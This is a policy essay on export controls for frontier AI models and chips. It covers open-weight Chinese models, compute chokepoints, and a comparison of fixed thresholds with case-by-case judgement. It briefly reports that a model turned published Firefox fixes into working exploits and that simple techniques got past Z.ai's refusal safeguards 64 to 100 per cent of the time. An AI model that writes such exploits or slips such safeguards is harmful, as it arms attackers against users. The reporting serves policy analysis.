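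Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Open-source projects often post the corrected code days or weeks before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to work out attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. Defenders who use AI to find flaws faster will produce more fixes for attackers to study, so software makers need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

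*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. Uren was writing about a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. He was right about where things were heading but somewhat early. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models, and defenders still had at least two months before GLM-5.3.

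A lead of a few months is useful in cybersecurity because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. It would help much less in biology, where the defence might be a new vaccine that takes far longer to test and manufacture. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. The model refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI set.

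### What Chinese developers hold back

Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish Kimi K3. Three days after it unveiled the model in July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that open weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can reach many more users than Moonshot's chips could serve. American chip controls may therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish, since a company short of chips gains more from letting others host its models. Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports, but the licence is unlikely to deter criminals.

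Chinese developers have begun to take some precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that allows almost unrestricted use and modification, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past these safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier Chinese open models.

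Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This is better than training a model to refuse, because people who download the model can often remove that training. But the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so Moonshot either removed too little or left other skills that made up for the loss. Someone with enough chips could also try to train the ability back in.

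Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the customers of a few closed-model companies. From August, programmers who had not been invited to join Glasswing could use GLM-5.3 to check their own code, but attackers got access to it on the same day.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) reports that China's government had not restricted open releases as of August. In a July speech, Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness", but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers took the first remark as an endorsement of publishing everything. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. If Beijing required a licence to publish the most capable models, open models could take considerably longer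 to match restricted ones, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. That delay would do more to keep American tiered access effective than most measures Washington could take alone.

### How other countries answered the June shutdown

The day after the June order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. On 14 June the city of Rio de Janeiro followed with an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare presents these releases, and another from the Japanese developer Sakana, as the market's response to Washington. The timing helped Z.ai's marketing, but models take too long to train for any of the three projects to have started after the order.

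The government withdrew the order after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and made further commitments. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. The availability of other models may have been part of the reason, but GLM-5.2 wasn't comparable in cybersecurity.

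The shutdown gave other governments a concrete argument for sovereign AI, the idea that a country should have models and data centres that no foreign government can switch off. Open weights make this affordable. Rio can keep running its model whatever Alibaba or Beijing does next, though it may depend on Alibaba for a better one. A country that trained its own frontier model would avoid that dependence, but it would need tens of thousands of chips, most of them designed in America.

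In December 2025 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and several other countries signed the Pax Silica declaration, committing them to cooperate on secure supplies of the minerals, chips and data centres that AI needs. It is a political declaration and gave the signatories no protected access to American models. When the Commerce Department issued its order six months later, a bank in Tokyo lost Fable 5 as quickly as a bank in a non-allied country would have. If Washington offers trusted partners privileged access, they will want to know whether it can withdraw that access just as abruptly.

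### Do tiers send buyers to rivals?

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold around the world. On this view, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the services around them and gain customers who depend on them. Every foreign buyer excluded by an American tier is then a potential customer for China, much as countries that couldn't buy American drones bought drones elsewhere. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to respond by making safer open models a national priority.

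An American company has since supplied a strong one. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. On Raschka's index, it matches the level that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. In June the US government had barred every foreigner from Fable 5, and by December any of them could download an American model of similar general ability. (The index doesn't show whether Ergo is as good at hacking, which was what had worried the government.)

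The opposing view is that the American lead is large enough to be useful. The best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. A bank that wants to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems before attackers do has good reason to wait for approval to use a closed model, even if a free model is available today.

Many other buyers would choose a cheaper model even if the United States didn't restrict its own. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Tiers probably matter most to buyers who would pay for the best model but can't risk suddenly losing access, and an unpredictable rule may harm these buyers more than a strict one.

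Analysts of export controls mostly defend them as a way to gain time. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that chip controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without domestic investment. An article in Just Security concludes that controls can make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier but can't determine who leads, because open models let people around the world build on each other's work.

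### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights and loses control of it, but only at chokepoints where someone still controls something users need. A rule about the published file itself would come too late.

The most obvious chokepoint is computing power, because a large model is useless without chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base. If each parameter takes one byte of memory, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the model needs at least

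2,800 / 80 = 35 chips,

plus some spare memory for the work itself. Few criminals own five servers full of H100s, but plenty of companies rent them out. The US rule on foreign data centres wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting that many either, since its threshold of 757 H100s leaves room for 21 copies of the model.

Smaller models are even harder to control this way. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which fit on four H100s by the same calculation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An export control can make people without good hardware wait to use a new open model, but the wait gets shorter as small models improve.

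Regulating cloud companies is more promising, because they can refuse customers. The US government could require American companies that host Kimi K3.1 Pro to filter dangerous requests, as Anthropic does with its own models. Customers who pay per request would then face similar safeguards whichever model they chose. A customer who rents chips and installs the weights would avoid the filters unless the cloud company inspected the work, which many customers would object to. Hosts outside American control could ignore the requirement.

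Governments have the most influence before a model's weights are published, while one company still holds the only copies. The United States could require American developers to test a model and get a licence before releasing its weights. That would cover Amazon but not Moonshot or Z.ai, so it might leave the market for open models to China. The United States can also restrict the chips that Chinese developers train on and try to stop them from distilling American models. Both measures can delay the next open model, but they don't affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have already been released.

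## Do fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement hold up better?

Fixed thresholds have held up better for AI chips, where officials deal with many similar sales, but only when officials revise the numbers quickly. Case-by-case judgement suits rarer decisions with higher stakes, such as whether a new model is too dangerous to release to the public. But the US government has often used it in ways that companies couldn't predict and courts could hardly check.

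Lawyers call a law that sets a fixed threshold a rule, and one that requires case-by-case judgement a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two approaches by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create because lawmakers have to decide the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use because each person subject to it, and the judge or official who applies it, has to work out what it requires. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

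Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. For n decisions, the two cost the same when

100 + n = 10 + 10n, or n = 10.

For five decisions, the standard is cheaper, at 60 against 105. For fifty, the rule is much cheaper, at 150 against 510.

A rule about technology also goes out of date. If officials have to spend another 100 rewriting it for each new generation of chips, while the standard's wording can stay the same, the savings of 9 per decision cover each rewrite after 100 / 9 ≈ 11.1 decisions. The rule is therefore worth rewriting only if each version is used for about twelve decisions or more.

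A limit on chips easily passes this test because exporters apply it to every order, but a definition of a dangerous model may not. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if officials had to rewrite the definition every year, they might use each version only a handful of times.

The sum so far leaves out mistakes. A rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. For example, a strict reading of the missile regime once blocked foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3, which shoots down ballistic missiles. CSIS explains that the booster could in principle have carried a heavy enough payload far enough to count as an offensive missile. Suppose the rule gets one case in ten wrong and the standard one in twenty, and each mistake costs 180. The average cost per decision is then 19 for both:

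1 + 0.10 × 180 = 10 + 0.05 × 180 = 19.

If mistakes cost more than that, case-by-case judgement costs less overall than a fixed threshold, however many decisions there are. This is another reason to prefer judgement for the most dangerous models, provided it leads to fewer mistakes.

Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, gives the main argument for letting officials depart from rules. Any rule broad enough to govern millions of people will be incomplete, sometimes ambiguous and sometimes unfair, and an official with some discretion can correct these faults. Schneider also warns that discretion weakens the advantages of rules and that officials may abuse it.

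Under export licensing, an exporter gets an answer before it ships anything, so it doesn't have to guess how a court will later apply a standard. But a chip designer has to commit to a product long before it can apply for a licence to sell it, and a data centre company has to order electricity before it knows whether its chips will arrive.

### What a bright line is good for

The US chip rules have been much harder to follow in practice than a bright-line rule should be, even though an exporter can work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet and an official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can repeat the calculation. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to 43 comments on the original rules of October 2022. One commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rules, and that other companies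 might break them without knowing it or turn down lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculations anyway.

A published threshold also gives fair notice to everyone, including the buyers it is meant to exclude. When companies asked for more time before new controls took effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers get key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It therefore put some controls into force quickly and corrected them later, which gave honest exporters less time to prepare.

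The third advantage of a fixed threshold is that companies have a hard time lobbying to change it, since officials have to make the change in public. The threshold of 4,800 TPP from October 2022 still defines the most tightly controlled category of chip. When the government opened H200 sales to China, it kept that threshold and changed how officials treat applications for chips above it. This suggests that companies can win an exception more easily than a new threshold, though a company that can get an exception has little reason to seek a new threshold.

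### How Nvidia designed below the line

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits, 4,800 TPP and 600 gigabytes a second for passing data to other chips. The rule included the second limit because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits.

Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, whose connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second. That was slow enough to exempt them from the rule, although the H800's TPP of 15,832 was the same as the H100's and more than three times the limit.

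The slower connections did some harm, but not much. Sending 1,200 gigabytes takes two seconds at 600 gigabytes a second and three seconds at 400. If a training run spends a fifth of its time waiting for data to move between chips, the whole run takes

0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

times as long. Engineers can reduce even that delay by having the chips calculate while they wait. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

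The government responded a year later, in October 2023, by dropping connection speed from the test, so that 4,800 TPP was enough to restrict a chip. Officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The rule also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains that this was to stop buyers from getting round the rule with a larger number of smaller chips.

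To see how density helps, suppose Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters. The full chip covers 814 square millimetres. Each quarter would have a TPP of 15,832 / 4 = 3,958, which is under 4,800, and a buyer could wire four of them together. But the density would stay the same:

15,832 / 814 = 3,958 / 203.5 ≈ 19.4.

The new limit was 5.92 for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600, so the quarters would have needed a licence too.

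The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a category for chips just below its main limits. Under its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), exporters had to notify the government before sending one of these chips to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether it needed a licence. A legal briefing on Mondaq called this category a "grey zone" for chips that complied with the limits but defeated the purpose of the rule.

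Nvidia designed its next chip, the H20, to fall below the grey zone as well. It announced the chip in November 2023, the month after the new rule came out. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The grey zone for a chip of its size began at 2,400.

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H800's processing power, which made it much weaker for training, but it was surprisingly good at running finished models. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, and for a single user this often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. If a model has 40 gigabytes of active weights, the H20 could produce at most 100 tokens a second and the H100 about 84. The 2023 limits covered arithmetic speed but not memory speed, shortly before models that reason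 at length made running models more important.

In April 2025, 17 months after Nvidia announced the H20, the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The government didn't publish a new threshold. In July it said it would approve licences after all. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that BIS approved sales in August on terms that gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. By then Nvidia was planning another chip for China, the B30, with a type of memory that the export controls didn't cover.

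These chips are mixed evidence on whether fixed thresholds work, though critics often cite them as proof that thresholds fail. The first threshold failed badly because Nvidia could escape it by changing a feature that didn't matter much. The second made Nvidia give up most of the chip's processing power, which is roughly what the government wanted, but it failed on something it didn't measure. The rules allowed these chips, so Nvidia broke no law by selling them.

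Chinese companies have designed around American limits too. ChangXin Memory reportedly recalculated the features of its chips to stay below the October 2022 limits. Companies can also get around lists of names. After the United States blacklisted Huawei, the company sold its Honor business, along with some research teams, to a group backed by the Chinese government. BIS didn't list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. Kaplow (1997) observes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people devise schemes to get round simple commands, so some complexity may be unavoidable. Each new measurement in the chip rules makes them harder to evade, but also more difficult to understand.

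### What discretion adds

Officials with discretion can act quickly. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect the day Anthropic received it, and the H20 requirement also needed no new regulation. But this advantage is limited, because BIS can also put a general rule into force without asking for comments first.

Discretion also lets officials take the buyer into account. A hospital and a missile laboratory might order the same 100 chips, and a rule based on TPP would treat both orders the same.

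Another argument for discretion is secrecy. Nvidia could design the H20 to fall 32 TPP below the grey zone because BIS had published the number. If officials kept their threshold secret, a company would have to leave a wider margin. But it could learn the number from their answers. Suppose a company knows that the secret threshold lies somewhere between 2,400 and 4,800 TPP. It asks about a design in the middle, then about one in the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. After five answers, it has narrowed the range to

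2,400 / 2^5 = 75 TPP.

A company couldn't build five chips just to ask officials about them, but it could ask about five settings of one chip. Secrecy works better for intelligence about a particular customer, because officials can use it once without revealing a general rule.

The strongest objection to discretion is that officials may use it to bargain. The H20 agreement gave the government a financial interest in approving the sales it was supposed to be judging. Some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing export licences. The Congressional Research Service raises both restrictions as questions for Congress without saying that the agreement was illegal. The H200 permission also came in exchange for a payment to the government, according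 to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Discretion also makes favouritism hard to rule out, as with the White House's unpublished list of trusted partners. It can weaken a rule that officially still stands, as when the United States declared that exports of slower drones overcame the missile control regime's presumption of denial.

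Another problem is uncertainty. The H20 went from legal to restricted to approved in about four months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the H200 decision and the push in Congress to restrict remote access together sent "mixed signals" about what the US government wanted. Permission didn't lead quickly to sales, either. In late February 2026, two months after President Trump announced the H200 decision, an official told Congress that Nvidia still hadn't sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

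Courts offer companies little protection against either thresholds or individual decisions, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts both from the ordinary court review that federal agencies face. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but usually not that they made an unreasonable choice. Still, a company that disagrees with BIS about a chip's TPP can recalculate it and point to the error, while it has no comparable way to show that a risk of diversion is "acceptable".

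### Four ways to combine them

Rules can combine a list with a catch-all. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific chemicals but also bans any poison meant for a weapon, listed or not. *Making tax law more certain* proposes a stronger version for tax. Parliament would pass a binding principle against avoidance, then write detailed rules as examples of it, and the principle would override any rule that conflicted with it. The paper argues that this makes the law more certain in fields that change quickly, because people can't use a rule's wording to defeat its purpose.

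A similar principle for chips would have required a licence for the A800 from the start, because Nvidia built it to give China almost the same chip that the government had just restricted. Nvidia could fairly have objected that the A800 complied with the government's own limit of 600 gigabytes a second. But only a few companies design these chips, and they could ask BIS for a ruling before starting production.

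In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers and a presumption of approval for most others in the countries it had newly added to the chip controls. Applicants could therefore guess the likely answer, and officials could still depart from it. But a presumption protects very little unless the law also limits the reasons for overcoming it. A better version would list those reasons in advance and make officials record which one they relied on. The list could include a buyer's plan to use the chips only for medical imaging, if an inspector can confirm it, but not a share of the revenue.

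Congress could also check the exceptions. The AI Overwatch Act, introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress before allowing adversaries to buy chips at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). Lawmakers review large arms sales in a similar way. A House committee approved legislation of this kind in January 2026.

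Thresholds can be written so that an agency can update them. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, recommends letting officials and citizens soften rigid rules by revising them openly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes thresholds modelled on the Basel III rules for banks, with requirements that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. The paper argues that developers would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one.

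That is probably true, but developers get no fair notice of a threshold they can't predict, and they can design around one that follows a published formula. The formula also affects how strict the limit is over time. The H20 has 15 per cent of the processing power of an H100 but under 7 per cent of that of the newer B200, so a law that fixes the limit at the H20's level becomes stricter relative to the best chips each year. A limit set at 15 per cent of the best chip on sale would keep China the same proportion behind, while letting it buy more powerful chips every year. Congress would have to decide whether it cares more about the gap or about what the chips can do.

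An end date forces officials to reconsider a rule that might otherwise outlive its purpose. The 2023 chip rule included a temporary licence that expired at the start of 2026. The legislation that the House committee approved would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, for at least two years (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)).

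Expiry dates on controls are risky when renewal needs wide agreement. If the missile regime's controls expired every five years, one member could end them by refusing to renew. End dates would be safer on exceptions and emergency orders. Unless someone made the case again, an exception would lapse and the restriction would return, or the emergency order would end.

### Where scholars of AI regulation disagree

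Most of the scholarship concerns what developers must do to make their models safe, not who may use them, but the same disagreement applies to access. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", under close supervision by regulators. More specific rules would follow as regulators learned which practices work. This is consistent with Kaplow's analysis, because writing a detailed rule wastes effort if officials have to rewrite it after a few uses.

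*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more favorable to thresholds. It acknowledges that most risks rise gradually while a threshold sets a single cutoff, and it treats the choice of number as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. It adds that thresholds can spare small companies from burdensome requirements, which a broad principle might not.

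The dispute is partly about how far to trust regulators and companies. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches* (Decker, 2018), a research paper for the UK government, says that goals encourage companies to experiment and take responsibility, while rules limit regulators' discretion and make them more accountable. Goals are a poor choice if the regulator has too few experts to question what a company tells it. RAND's strictest model for AI security, from Mitch and colleagues, combines goals and rules by requiring developers to take some specific steps and letting them choose how to achieve other results.

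### What suits chips, models and customers

For chips, the best combination is a numerical threshold that BIS updates at least once a year and a power to restrict new chips designed to fall just below it. Exporters could apply the threshold to thousands of orders, while officials judged only those few chips. If BIS used the power, it would have to publish a revised threshold within, say, six months or let the restriction lapse. Under this system, the H20 would have faced a licence requirement in early 2024, and Nvidia's rivals would have known by that summer which kinds of memory counted.

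Hosted models need more judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk from frontier AI, and recommends combining capability tests with evidence about attackers and the damage they could do. Compute thresholds are too unreliable to determine who gets access, but officials can use them to choose which models to examine. To decide on access, officials should publish the abilities they are worried about, judge each model against them and give reasons.

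An emergency order should also expire quickly. If the June 2026 directive had been limited to 14 days, the Commerce Department would have had to justify renewing it on 26 June, the day it readmitted a list of organisations to Mythos 5. The department could have kept the details of the bypass secret and still said which dangerous ability it was trying to control. Anthropic would then have known what to fix, and a court could have reviewed a specific justification.

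Written rules should settle ordinary customer applications. Developers handle too many applications to judge each one from scratch, and a small security firm needs to know whether it qualifies before it pays for an accreditation. Officials and developers can save individual judgement for applicants to the top tiers, such as firms that want to test power grids, and for applicants an intelligence agency has warned about.

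Keeping the signs of fraud private is a reasonable exception to openness. BIS publicly advises looking closely at customers founded after October 2022, so smugglers know to buy an older company. A developer could publish what an honest applicant needs to qualify and keep its fraud checks private. Honest firms would then know which document to send or which decision to appeal, without dishonest firms learning how they were detected.
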